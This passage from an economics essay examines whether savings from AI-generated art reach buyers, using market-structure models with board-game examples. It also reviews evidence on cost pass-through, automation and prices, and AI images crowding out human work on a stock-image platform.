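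| One-off cost per game | Circular market: games | Circular market: price | Taste for variety: games | Taste for variety: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (paid art) | 8 | $30 | 8 | $30 |
| $110,000 (AI art) | 10 | $26 | 14 | $30 |
| $50,000 (75% cut) | 16 | $20 | 32 | $30 |

In both models, new firms eventually enter and remove most or all of the extra profit. Buyers gain lower prices and a somewhat better choice in Salop's model, and only more choice in Dixit and Stiglitz's. The extra choice is worth more in Dixit and Stiglitz's model, where the market provides as much variety as it could without subsidies, than in Salop's, where it provides too much.

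The circular market seems closer to a family that buys one board game for Christmas, and the taste-for-variety model closer to a collector who buys ten a year. Neither model has to hold exactly. Dixit and Stiglitz also work out a version in which buyers' sensitivity to price depends on how much each firm sells, and in that version a change in the one-off cost can change the price.

### Buyers who make their own

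A seller can also lose its markup without any new firm entering if customers can use AI themselves, as the restaurant owners who stopped hiring photographers did. Suppose a customer could generate a portrait with $1 of AI and half an hour of their time, which they value at $10, and a studio's portrait would be worth $15 more to them. They will pay the studio at most $26, whatever its costs.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, analyze this kind of competition between free AI and sellers of information, such as news and reviews. Each seller can charge each buyer a different price. It charges the value of its product to that buyer minus the value of the buyer's best alternative, which may be a rival's product or the AI.

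Take two readers of a paid newsletter. The first values it at $60 and the nearest rival at $20, so she pays $40. The second values both at $40 and can play them off against each other, so he pays nothing. The effect of AI depends on how good it is:

- If its answers are worth $10 to each reader, nothing changes.
- If they are worth $30, the first reader's price falls to $30. She still buys the newsletter, and so does the second reader.
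- If they are worth $45, the first reader pays $15 and the second switches to AI.

In the middle case, AI lowers the price even though no one has switched to it, so AI can affect sellers even when few people use it instead of buying. Loyal customers benefit first because they were paying the most. If the newsletter charged everyone the same price, the effect would be less targeted, since it could not cut the price only for the first reader.

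This limit on prices applies whether or not the seller uses AI. It matters most for pictures, jingles and short texts, which customers can use straight from the software. The limit is weaker for a board game, because an image generator does not provide the rules, a tested design or a box of printed cards.

### Has AI made it cheaper to enter?

The long-run argument depends on new firms entering the market, and there is evidence that more are doing so. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used records of all new firms registered in China up to the end of 2024. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of new firms grew fastest in places that already had more people with AI skills. Cai, Gu and colleagues attribute 6.0% of all new firms in the country to this effect. All of the increase came from small firms, especially those of first-time founders, while the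 number of new large firms fell. The 6.0% estimate is too high if those places would have grown faster after 2022 for other reasons.

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. ChatGPT made it easier to launch a product alone, but teams used AI to improve their products and still dominate the top of the rankings. In terms of Salop's circle, many newcomers may be too weak to take customers from established sellers, so the effect on prices could be much smaller than the number of launches suggests.

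Evidence about games themselves is thinner. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that, over 40 recorded attempts, one AI platform took an average of about five minutes to write a production plan for a game. The average plan had 59 separate tasks. The study relies on inside access to the platform, and its claim that AI also opens the industry to regions with few developers is based on cost calculations, not measurements. Planning is also a small part of making a game, and somebody still has to do the tasks in the plan.

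The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) concludes that ready-made AI tools may lower fixed costs and the size a firm needs to compete. It warns that larger firms may be better able to afford to adopt AI and fit it into their work, and notes that many of its examples come from press reports. The OECD also reports that the best-performing organizations cut their spending on outside creative work by 30% when they moved it to generative AI.

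A saving of that size may be too small to attract new publishers. In the circular market with eight publishers, a 30% cut in the art bill would reduce each publisher's one-off costs from $200,000 to $170,000. If a ninth entered, each would sell about 8,900 copies at a markup of about $17.80, earning about $158,000 before one-off costs, and all nine would lose money. So no one enters, the price stays at $30, and each of the eight publishers keeps the $30,000 it saves. Newcomers may also have to spend more on advertising, another one-off cost, to be noticed among all the other new games.

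## A saving one firm has and a saving every firm has

The calculations so far assume either a publisher with no rivals or a market where every seller switches to AI at once. A publisher that replaces its illustrators usually has some rivals that have switched and others that have not. How far its price falls depends on what those rivals pay for their art.

Economists distinguish a *firm-specific saving*, which lowers one firm's costs but not its rivals', from an *industry-wide saving*, which is available to every firm in the market. A firm usually keeps more of a saving that its rivals lack, while most of a saving that every firm has tends to reach buyers if it lowers the cost per copy.

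### Two publishers with rival games

Suppose two publishers, A and B, each sell a game that comes with a card showing a portrait of the buyer. Each copy costs $20 to supply, of which $13 is printing and freight and $7 goes to the illustrator. AI can draw the portrait for $1, saving $6 a copy.

The standard model for this situation goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling. It resembles Salop's circle, except that the players are spread evenly along a line, with A's game at one end and B's at the other. Here t, the loss of enjoyment over the full length of the line, is $12, and every player buys one of the two games. A player at distance x from A finds them equally good when

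pA + 12x = pB + 12(1 − x)

so A's share of the players is 1/2 + (pB − pA)/24. A's profit is highest when its markup, pA − cA, equals pB − pA + 12. B faces the same problem from the other end, and solving the two conditions together gives

pA = t + (2cA + cB)/3

Each publisher's price therefore depends on both publishers' costs, with its own cost counting twice as much. When both costs are $20, both charge $32. If only A adopts AI, its cost falls to $14, and its best reply to B's $32 price is $29. B would then lose players, so it cuts its price to $30.50. A replies with $28.25, and prices eventually settle at $28 for A and $30 for B. If B adopts AI as well, both charge $26.

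| Who uses AI | A's price | B's price | A's markup | B's markup | A's share of players | Average gain per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $32 | $32 | $12 | $12 | 50% | – |
| A only | $28 | $30 | $14 | $10 | 58% | $3.08 |
| Both | $26 | $26 | $12 | $12 | 50% | $6.00 |

In the second row, A is an *adopter*, a firm that replaces paid artists with AI, and B is an *abstainer*, a rival that keeps paying them. A passes on $4 of its $6 saving to players and keeps $2. B has to cut its price by $2 although its costs have not changed, so A earns more and B earns less. Players who still choose B for its illustrated portraits also pay $2 less because of A's use of AI.

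When both publishers adopt, the players get the whole $6 saving. The markup depends on how strongly players prefer one game to the other, and cheaper portraits don't change that. This result assumes that every player buys one of the two games. If some would go without at $32, a lower price would bring in new customers, and the publishers would usually keep part of the saving, as the monopolist did.

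Only costs per copy appear in the formula, so a saving on commissioned art would leave both prices at $32.

The gap is wider when rivals sell the same product. In Cournot competition with straight-line demand and n firms, the price is the sum of the highest price any buyer would pay and every firm's unit cost, divided by n + 1. So a saving by one firm lowers the price by 1/(n + 1) of that saving, while the same saving by every firm lowers it by n/(n + 1).

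| Number of firms | Price cut if one firm saves $6 | Price cut if all save $6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $4.80 |
| 9 | $0.60 | $5.40 |

When there are very many firms, a saving that only one of them has does not change the price, but a saving that all of them have reaches buyers in full. People who say that competition forces firms to pass on their savings are usually thinking of the case in the last column.

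### Estimates from office supplies and oil refining

The best-known estimate of this gap comes from a merger case. When the American office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot tried to merge in the 1990s, they argued that customers would benefit from the merged firm's lower costs, and said that two thirds of past cost reductions had reached customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which sued to stop the merger, replied that only the merged firm would have the new savings, so what mattered was how Staples had responded to savings its rivals did not share.

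*Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues, 1998) sets out the analysis Ashenfelter presented for the Commission. It covers 30 products that both chains sold in 1995 and 1996, with monthly prices and costs from about 500 Staples stores. When the economists related Staples' price only to its own cost, a 10% fall in cost went with a 5.7% fall in price, not far from what the chains claimed. They then added Office Depot's cost for the same product, as a measure of cost changes common to the industry. In this second analysis, a 10% fall in Staples' cost alone went with a price cut of only 1.5%, while a 10% fall in both chains' costs went with a cut of about 8.5%. The judge relied on the 1.5% estimate when he blocked the merger.

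The pass-through rates usually quoted from these results, 15% and 85%, are elasticities, so they understate pass-through in dollars. Suppose a pen costs Staples 80 cents and sells for $1 (the real prices and costs are confidential). If Staples alone saves 8 cents, it lowers the price by 1.5 cents, or about 19% of the saving. If both chains save 8 cents, the price falls by 8.5 cents, slightly more than the saving.

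The merging firms objected that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Pens made up 17 of the 30 products but only 2.3% of Staples' sales, and Staples classed 27 of the 30 as price-sensitive. Ashenfelter and colleagues replied that they got nearly identical results from a second set of products, which the merging firms' own expert had assembled for another purpose. They also found no significant difference between the effects of cost increases and cost decreases, whereas Peltzman had found one in his study of 242 markets. Their estimate for Staples alone is still far below the 67% in the example of the two games. One reason may be that both chains sold the same pens, while A and B sell different games.

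Oil refining gives a sharper test, because refiners sell nearly identical fuel and their costs diverged for reasons unrelated to their customers. *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* (Muehlegger and Sweeney, 2017) uses confidential records of what each American refiner paid for crude oil and charged for its products from 2004 to 2015. Fracking nearly doubled the country's oil production after 2008, but a ban on exporting crude and a shortage of pipelines kept much of the new oil in the middle of the country. Refineries there, especially those built to process light oil, bought it at a discount, while coastal refineries paid closer to world prices.

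When one refiner's crude cost changed by a dollar and its rivals' costs did not, its price changed by only five to seven cents. Muehlegger and Sweeney use the example of a carbon tax that would add an average of $1.43 to the cost of refining a barrel to show what happens as more rivals share the change.

| Who pays the tax | Rise in price per barrel | Share of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| One refinery | $0.08 | 6% |
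| The refinery and its regional rivals | $0.38 | 27% |
| All American refineries | $0.46 | 32% |
| All American refineries and imported fuel | $1.37 | 96% |

Even a tax on every refinery in the United States is far from industry-wide, because those refineries compete with imported fuel. Likewise, if American publishers cut their costs by switching to AI art while equally popular European publishers did not, American prices would fall by less than if both had switched.

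Muehlegger and Sweeney also point out that researchers can misjudge the effect of a cost change when they compare affected firms with unaffected ones, as they often do. In the example of the two games, someone who compared A's $28 with B's $30 would conclude that AI had cut prices by $2, but A's price fell by $4, and B's fell by $2 because of A. If both publishers had adopted AI, the comparison would have shown no effect, although both prices would have fallen by $6. Several studies of automation compare firms in this way.

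### What robots did to prices in France

Economists have used French company records to study what happened when manufacturers automated, and two groups came to different views about prices.

In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2020) used customs records from 1994 to 2013 to identify firms that used robots. Firms became more productive after they imported robots, but their lead in sales over other firms did not grow. The researchers concluded in the 2020 draft that the gains "may not be entirely passed on to consumers" and that markups had probably risen.

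That was an inference from sales, since the study had no data on prices. If customers can easily switch between suppliers, a price cut should increase revenue. With a demand elasticity of 3, for example, a firm that cuts its price by 4% sells about 13% more and brings in 8.5% more revenue. In that case, flat revenue suggests the firm did not cut its price much. But if the elasticity is 1, revenue stays the same however far the price falls.

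In their 2023 draft, Bonfiglioli and colleagues made a weaker claim, that productivity gains need not lead to lower prices relative to competitors. The abstract of the published version (2024) does not mention prices. One result in the 2023 draft points toward price cuts. Exposure to robots raised sales more in sectors where customers can easily substitute one firm's product for another's, which is where price cuts would bring in the most revenue.

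The study compares firms within the same narrow industry, so its findings are "relative to competitors". If robots lowered prices by the same amount at every firm in an industry, including those that didn't use robots, the comparison would not show it.

In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) used price data for French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017. When a firm invested in modern industrial equipment, its export prices fell, its sales grew, and its competitors employed fewer people. Across whole industries, they found that investment led to lower consumer prices and higher profits.

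According to the summary of the first draft by ITIF (2020), an American technology policy think tank, each dollar spent on automation raised sales by 37 cents and profits by 78 cents, and lowered consumer prices by 5 cents. Measuring the effect in cents per dollar spent doesn't make sense for prices, and the later draft gives 0.37 as an elasticity. The figures more likely mean that 1% more automation goes with 0.37% higher sales, 0.78% higher profits and 0.05% lower prices.

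On that reading, owners and buyers both gained. If an industry with sales of $100 million and profits of $10 million automates 10% more, its profits rise by about $780,000, and lower prices save its customers about $500,000 on what they already buy. If its profits had started at $5 million, owners would gain about $390,000, which is less than customers would save. The Cato Institute's *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation*, a research brief on the same work, describes the gains as "broadly shared among workers, consumers, and firm owners".

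The two groups also measured different things. Bonfiglioli and colleagues counted robots, which take over particular tasks, whereas Aghion and colleagues counted industrial equipment in general and, more narrowly, imported automation machinery. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widened their definition to include other machines for lifting, handling and welding, the job losses they had found were no longer statistically significant. An image generator that takes over an illustrator's commission is more like a robot than like factory equipment in general.

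Robots were also rare. Only 859 of the 57,110 French manufacturers in the 2023 draft ever imported one, about 1.5%, so most robot users had a saving that most of their rivals lacked. The models above predict that such firms keep a good part of the gain. Aghion and colleagues found something similar between countries. In industries with a lot of import competition, sales and jobs grew with investment, probably at the expense of foreign firms, but there was no significant effect in other industries. A French publisher is unlikely to win customers from foreign publishers with AI art, because those publishers can use the same image models.

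### Which kind of saving an image model brings

An image model that anyone can rent can, in principle, lower costs for every firm in an industry. A French car-parts maker had to find the money for a robot, install it and reorganize production around it. A restaurant that makes its own food pictures needs only a cheap subscription, and the restaurant next door can buy the same one. Secrecy does little to protect a firm's advantage, since rivals can often see that the firm has switched.

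Prices, however, depend on what rivals actually pay, and some rivals will not have switched to AI. While B still pays illustrators, A's saving affects prices as if only A could make it, even if B could make the same saving next month. That period could be short, since Caixin described AI as taking over China's short-drama industry in 90 days. It could also last for years if some firms refuse to use AI, either on principle or because their customers object.

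Some adopters will save more than others because they are better at checking and correcting the pictures. Suppose A saves $6 a copy and B only $3, so that their costs are $14 and $17. The formula gives prices of $27 and $28. A passes on $5 of its $6 saving, but B has to cut its price by $4, which is more than it saved. The refineries show the same pattern. Muehlegger and Sweeney calculate that under the widest version of the carbon tax, 45% of refiners would raise their prices by more than their own tax bill, because their rivals' bills would be higher.

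The company that sells the AI can also capture some of an industry-wide saving. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes an AI supplier with market power that can charge access fees, which work like one-off costs, and usage fees, which raise the cost of each unit its customers produce. If the supplier charged both publishers $3 for a portrait instead of $1, each copy would cost them $16 and both would charge $28 instead of $26. Players would pay the full extra $2 because the higher fee would raise both publishers' costs by the same amount.

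Prices could also fall by more than the saving if AI makes rival products more alike. In *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025) build a model related to Hotelling's in which generative AI lowers the cost per copy, pulls products closer together and raises the fixed cost of access to the technology. Prices fall, but new firms find it harder to enter. If A's and B's games looked so similar that t fell from $12 to $9, and both had costs of $14, they would charge $23. The price would have fallen by $9 after a saving of $6, and the extra $3 would come from players no longer having two distinct styles to choose between.

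Image models save money for firms across the industry, but at different times and in different amounts. Where art is part of the cost of each copy, early adopters should keep a share of the saving until enough rivals follow, after which buyers should get most of it. Where art is a one-off cost, neither early nor widespread adoption changes the price until new sellers enter the market.

### Prices in the industries that use AI most

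Industry-wide statistics should eventually show whether AI savings reach buyers, but the findings of several 2026 studies differ even on whether AI raises or lowers prices.

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. It groups 61 private industries by their sectors' AI use, as measured in a Census survey, and compares the top quarter with the rest. The table shows the average yearly growth in the prices that each group's producers charged, weighting every industry equally.

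| | Before 2022 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

The difference between the two changes is about 2.3 points a year, which matches their statistical model's estimate. Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose faster than before, but by much less than prices elsewhere during a burst of inflation.

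Highfill and Samuels also split price growth into the contributions of each input. Pay added 1.1 points a year less to price growth in AI-intensive industries than in others, which accounts for about half of the gap. Materials account for another 0.2 points, but services offset them. Capital offsets about one point more, although that estimate isn't statistically significant. Together, the inputs explain only about 0.2 points of the gap. The remaining 2.1 points are counted as productivity, a category that includes everything the inputs cannot explain.

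There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused this pattern, although it is what one would expect if AI had cut costs and competition had passed the savings on. Materials made up about 5% of the value of output in the AI-intensive industries before 2022, against 25% in the others, so the two groups differed long before generative AI. Supply problems and energy prices also hit industries very unevenly in those two years. The AI-intensive group has only 11 industries, which gives the study 22 observations for the period that matters. Highfill and Samuels say that they do not establish a cause, and BEA's *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices*, a summary for general readers, repeats the warning. BEA does not yet measure how much each industry spends on AI.

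The data also end in 2023, when image generators were new. The AI-intensive group probably includes film, music or publishing, because the value of past films, books and recordings makes up about 3.5% of its output and almost none of the other group's. But an average across 11 industries can't show what happened to the price of an illustrated book.

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He built a quarterly index of US AI activity from patents, investment, AI-related capital use and data-center activity, and estimated that AI added an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation between 2007 and 2025, and more towards the end of the period. He also compared industries by their exposure to AI, measured by how much of their work consists of analysis, information processing and reasoning. After late 2022, producer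 prices in the more exposed industries rose by an extra 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year.

Much of Abo-Zaid's explanation has little to do with whether firms pass on their savings. Building data centers takes electricity, equipment and specialized workers, and competition for them raises prices elsewhere. A publisher could therefore cut the price of its game while AI pushed up its customers' electricity bills. He also discusses work with an economic model from the St. Louis Fed, in which merely expecting future gains from AI makes households and firms spend more now. His estimate of 0.2 points also depends on how closely AI investment and inflation move together, and both were higher in the 2020s than in the 2010s for reasons that may be unrelated.

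A third study, by the economist José Carreño of Oregon State University, finds that prices have risen more slowly in sectors where AI is most useful. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*, Carreño combined data on occupations' exposure to AI with federal data on new businesses and producer prices. By 2025, start-up growth in highly exposed sectors was about 9 percentage points above what earlier trends implied. Prices in those sectors moved in line with prices elsewhere before the pandemic, but they rose more slowly from around 2021, and the gap widened in 2025.

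The start-up result fits with other research. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes one study that found firm formation rose by more than 10% after the release of ChatGPT in the industries where AI can help founders most, and another that found about 20% more start-ups in more exposed industries. Savings on one-off costs reach buyers mainly through new sellers, so these results matter more for commissioned art than the price data do. However, hiring at newly opened workplaces has not yet risen with exposure to AI, so many of the new firms may be very small.

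Carreño's price result is harder to attribute to generative AI, because the gap opened in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Disrupted supply chains explain part of the gap, as Asia Business Daily notes, but it did not close when the disruptions ended.

Carreño and Abo-Zaid both compare producer prices in industries with more and less exposure to AI, and they get opposite results. Their different starting points may explain some of the disagreement. If prices in industries that depend on raw materials jumped in 2021 and 2022 and then eased, prices in AI-exposed industries would look low against a pre-pandemic baseline and high against one that includes the surge. This cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Carreño finds the gap widening in 2025, well after the surge. Abo-Zaid also cites research on European industries by Borowski and colleagues, in which more use of AI went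 with lower producer-price inflation.

None of these studies is strong evidence about what buyers get from AI art, because they lump together every use of AI, from customer service to programming, and compare industries that differ in many other ways. The estimates for office supplies and refineries concern much older and plainer products, but they have a clear source of variation in costs, so they are a better guide to what a publisher will do when its rivals' costs fall too.

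### Labor's share and profit margins

People who think that owners keep the savings often point to labor's share of income, the part of an industry's or country's income that goes to workers. Highfill and Samuels found that labor's share of the value of output fell in the AI-intensive industries in 2022 and 2023. The yearly change in labor's share was 1.1 points lower than in other industries, and the yearly change in capital's share was 0.8 points higher. In these accounts the shares of all inputs add up to the value of output, so capital's share includes profit. Workers with and without a college degree both lost ground.

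In France, Aghion and colleagues also found that investment in equipment lowered labor's share of the value a firm adds. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that robots had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on that share.

A falling labor share shows that workers get a smaller part of the total, but not who gets the rest. In the market with two publishers, the illustrator received $7 of the $32 price, or 22%, before AI, and receives nothing after both publishers adopt it. Each publisher's markup stays at $12 a copy, but it rises from 37.5% to 46% of the price because the price falls to $26. The players receive all of the savings, though someone who looked only at these percentages might conclude that the owners had taken them.

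If the publishers had kept the price at $32, the markup would have risen to $18, or 56% of the price. Both outcomes raise the percentage margin and eliminate the illustrator's share, but they differ in the price and the dollar markup, which industry accounts rarely report for a particular product. A country's labor share is even harder to interpret because it also changes when spending moves between industries, such as from restaurants, which employ many people relative to their revenue, to data centers, which employ few.

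AI can also raise margins without making production cheaper. Abo-Zaid cites work by Adams and colleagues, who used job advertisements to identify firms that were adopting AI tools for setting prices. Those firms' sales and markups grew faster than other firms'. A publisher could use one AI system to cut the cost of its portraits and another to identify which players would still pay $32 for them.

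## Savings spent on more or better work instead of lower prices

The example so far has assumed that the publisher sells the same game however much the art costs. Cheaper art also lets it illustrate every card instead of one in three, or release an expansion each spring. Players can gain from these additions even if the price goes up.

Suppose that doubling the art makes every player willing to pay $6 more, which raises the price at which nobody buys the game from $70 to $76. The publisher's most profitable price is then $43, and it sells 11,000 copies. Before the cost of the extra art, its profit rises by $63,000 and consumer surplus rises by $31,500. A $6 fall in the cost per copy produced the same gains, with the price at $37, because the gains depend only on the gap between what a copy is worth to players and what it costs to supply.

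Illustrators would charge $100,000 for the extra art, so commissioning it before AI would have cut the publisher's profit by $37,000. With AI the art costs $10,000, and profit rises from $190,000 to $243,000. If the publisher keeps the price at $40 instead, it sells 12,000 copies and makes a profit of $240,000, while players gain $66,000.

The publisher adds art because another picture is now cheap. The $90,000 it saved on the first batch is a reason to add more only if it previously lacked the cash and could not borrow it. The publisher stops fairly soon, because a third batch pays for itself only if it raises what each player would pay by about another 90 cents.

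### When rivals match each other's improvements

Suppose two publishers, A and B, sell rival games that cost $20 a copy to make and sell for $32, and they split 20,000 players evenly. Each earns $120,000 before one-off costs, which include $40,000 paid to illustrators. AI can produce the same art for $10,000, or four times as much for $40,000, and the larger set makes a game worth $6 more to every player.

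| Who quadruples its art | A's price | B's price | A's earnings after art | B's earnings after art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $32 | $32 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| A only | $34 | $30 | $123,300 | $73,300 |
| Both | $32 | $32 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Each publisher does better by adding the art, whatever the other does, so both add it. They end up earning $80,000, the same as when they paid illustrators, and prices haven't changed. The players get $120,000 worth of better games.

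John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* analyses this kind of rivalry. A sunk cost is a one-off cost that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. If technology fixes that cost at F, Sutton's basic model predicts √(S/F) firms, where S is the total amount buyers spend, so a lower F means more firms. But if firms can win customers by spending more on quality or advertising, they start to outspend one another once the market is large enough relative to costs, and the market then supports fewer firms than the formula predicts.

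Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, calculate how this affects buyers. In their numerical example, firms start competing on quality when the market has about three firms. Only costs relative to market size matter in the model, so cutting every one-off cost by 75% has the same effect as making the market four times as large. Starting from the point where quality competition begins, such a cut roughly doubles quality and raises the price by 8%, so buyers get over 80% more quality per dollar. Each firm ends up spending about a third more on one-off costs than before the cut, and new entry keeps profit at zero. In Salop's circular market, the same cut halved the markup and doubled the number of sellers.

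Which of these happens depends partly on how firms produce quality. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compares restaurants and daily newspapers across American cities. A better meal costs more every time a restaurant serves it, and larger cities have a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share of the market. Improving a newspaper mostly adds a one-time cost in the newsroom, and larger cities have better newspapers but not many more of them. Commissioned art is also mostly a one-time cost.

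AI could also stop publishers competing on art. If they can all reach the same standard for very little money, spending more on pictures gives none of them an advantage, and they may compete on game design or advertising instead, where money still makes a difference.

Companies that say they put their AI savings into quality, like the board-game maker on Gamefound, may be describing an escalation, or a modest improvement that leaves most of the saving with the owners. Their art budgets would help show which. Zalando reports a 90% fall in the cost of producing images and also makes many more of them, but it would have to make ten times as many to spend what it used to.

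### Stock images at a fixed price

The most detailed evidence on this comes from a market where prices could not adjust. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image platforms, where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy ready-made pictures by subscription. The platform charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33% of the price. On a plan that costs $30 a month for ten images, the artist gets $1 each time a subscriber uses one.

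In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images, starting about six months later. Sellers had to label these images and faced suspension if they lied. The platform still refused AI images that showed real brands, mainly because of copyright. Goldberg and Lam treat each of 1,841 search terms, such as "road rage", as a separate market, and use the 395 terms about brands as the control group. If the number of new images had doubled in both groups, the estimated effect of AI would be zero.

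The table shows their estimates for the period after the policy took effect, along with those from the newer version that Goldberg (2026) summarizes in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Change per month relative to branded markets | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
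| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images without AI | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 version gives 78% for new images and 39% for sales, but those are changes in logarithms, which the table converts into ordinary percentages.

Economists call the fall in human output and the exit of human sellers *crowd-out*. Some of this crowd-out began before the policy took effect. In the six months after the announcement, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 16%, and their output of new images fell by about 14%.

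Because the price was fixed, sellers could not pass savings on as lower prices, and buyers could gain only from the images themselves. The fixed price also rules out discounts as the reason for the extra sales. Competition hurt sellers by making each picture less likely to sell. In the unbranded markets, the share of new images that sold fell from 24% before AI to about 19%. At $1 a sale, the average new picture's earnings fell from 24 cents to about 19 cents. An artist who can generate pictures quickly can make up the difference by producing more, but a photographer who has to travel and hire models may not be able to.

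Because the price is fixed, sales don't show how much buyers value the images. A subscriber who would have paid $50 for a picture and another who would barely have paid $3 each count as one sale, so the study cannot estimate consumer surplus. It also cannot show whether sellers would have charged less for AI images if they had been free to. Goldberg and Lam doubt that pricing AI images separately would help human artists, since a lower price would attract more buyers to AI images and a higher one would encourage people to make more of them.

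The size of the increase in sales is uncertain. The researchers knew whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in the month it appeared. When they instead spread sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the increase was only about 13%, while the fall in sales of human-made images stayed at about a third. Some artists and buyers may also have moved between branded and unbranded markets, which would distort the comparison. A check that matched markets with very dissimilar images gave broadly similar results for production.

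The gains in quality and variety are smaller than the growth in volume. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with software trained on images from before the policy to predict from a picture's content whether it will sell. The score of new images rose from about 49.4 to 49.9. The score of human-made images rose by about 0.1, probably because weaker artists left. In the 2026 version of their paper, they report larger quality gains of 10% overall and 2% for human-made images.

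To measure variety, they compared new pictures with the typical older picture in the same market. They estimate that new images became 2.8% to 3.5% less similar to the older ones, and that the spread among new images grew by about 6%. The 2025 introduction gives the first figure as 28% to 35%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. In the 2026 version, Goldberg adds that AI images cluster heavily around the same characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers.

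### Niche subjects and pictures of people

The platform's smaller markets, those with up to 374 images before AI, grew the most.

| Type of market | New images | New images without AI | Sales | Sales of images without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |
| Mostly people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |
| Mostly other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |

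Goldberg and Lam infer that high production costs had kept some niche markets small. That fits the example of the second game that nobody would publish until AI made its art cheap. They also write that AI takes over niche markets almost completely, but in their own estimates, human-made output and sales fell less in small markets than in large ones. A smaller share of the human-made images in small markets now sells, though, so more artists may leave those markets later.

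Pictures of people are expensive to produce because someone has to hire models, and the number of new pictures of people rose sharply. Sellers must also provide a signed release for any recognizable person, which is awkward when an AI picture resembles someone. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule gives photographers a way to stand out. Fewer photographers left these markets than left others, but sales of human-made images fell by about as much as elsewhere, so the rule seems to have done more to keep photographers in these markets than to protect their income.

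### When more work makes good work harder to find

More images help buyers only if they can find the ones they want. In the model accompanying Goldberg and Lam's study, a buyer who visits the platform looks at one image chosen at random and buys it if it suits them. Better images and a larger selection make people more likely to visit.

Suppose 1,000 people might want a picture, and 300 of 1,000 possible sellers offer one each. With the values from Goldberg and Lam's simulation, a visitor has a 25% chance of liking a human-made image. Then another 300 sellers add AI images, and the original 300 stay.

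| Chance that a visitor buys an AI image | Visitors | Total sales | Sales of human-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI images | 550 | 138 | 138 |
| 25% | 850 | 213 | 106 |
| 12.5% | 788 | 148 | 98 |
| 6.25% | 756 | 118 | 95 |

Human sellers lose in every case because half of the visitors now see an AI image. Total sales rise even when AI images are half as likely to please as human ones, because the larger selection attracts more visitors, but total sales fall if AI images are bad enough. Economists call it *congestion* when extra products lower buyers' chances of finding a good one.

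Total sales rose on the real platform, so congestion was not strong enough to shrink the market, though it may still have had some effect. The quality of newly made human images rose, but the quality of those that buyers chose did not detectably improve. Goldberg and Lam think the large number of AI images made good images harder to find.

The platform also tries to keep the number of AI submissions manageable. Moderators review every submission, and a member of a sellers' forum wrote that the company had hired many more of them because 85% to 90% of the million new items arriving each week were AI. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports 342 million photographs and 313 million AI images on Adobe Stock, the software company Adobe's image marketplace, and says Adobe allegedly limited uploads in response. A market without moderation or upload limits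 could fare worse.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, make a more pessimistic case. They call the clutter "information pollution" and subtract its cost from what every buyer gains:

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, p is the price, D is the amount of AI content, β is how much clutter bothers buyers, and η is a scaling factor. Once there is a lot of AI content, every buyer loses about 0.69β each time it doubles. If β is $5, that loss is about $3.50, more than the $3 price cut that players got from AI portraits.

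In Zhang and Zhang's model, cheaper AI lowers total welfare when β is high enough, even though prices fall. In their simulations, welfare rises steadily with the use of AI when β is 0.5 and falls sharply when β is 2.5. AI's quality is capped in the model, so people with modest skills use it and the most skilled keep working by hand. Nobody makes work just above the cap, because it would cost much more to make than AI work and sell for only a little more.

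None of this rests on market data. Zhang and Zhang picked settings at which some human creators survive and others do not, so the survival of a few is an assumption. Their model also fixes the ceiling on AI quality, whereas real AI systems keep improving. It assumes that clutter burdens everyone equally, including a collector who orders each new game from a publisher she already knows. Buyers who rely on familiar names, reviews or friends should lose much less. A flood of cheap work could therefore favor established sellers over unknown ones, whatever the quality of their work.

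### Three times as many books

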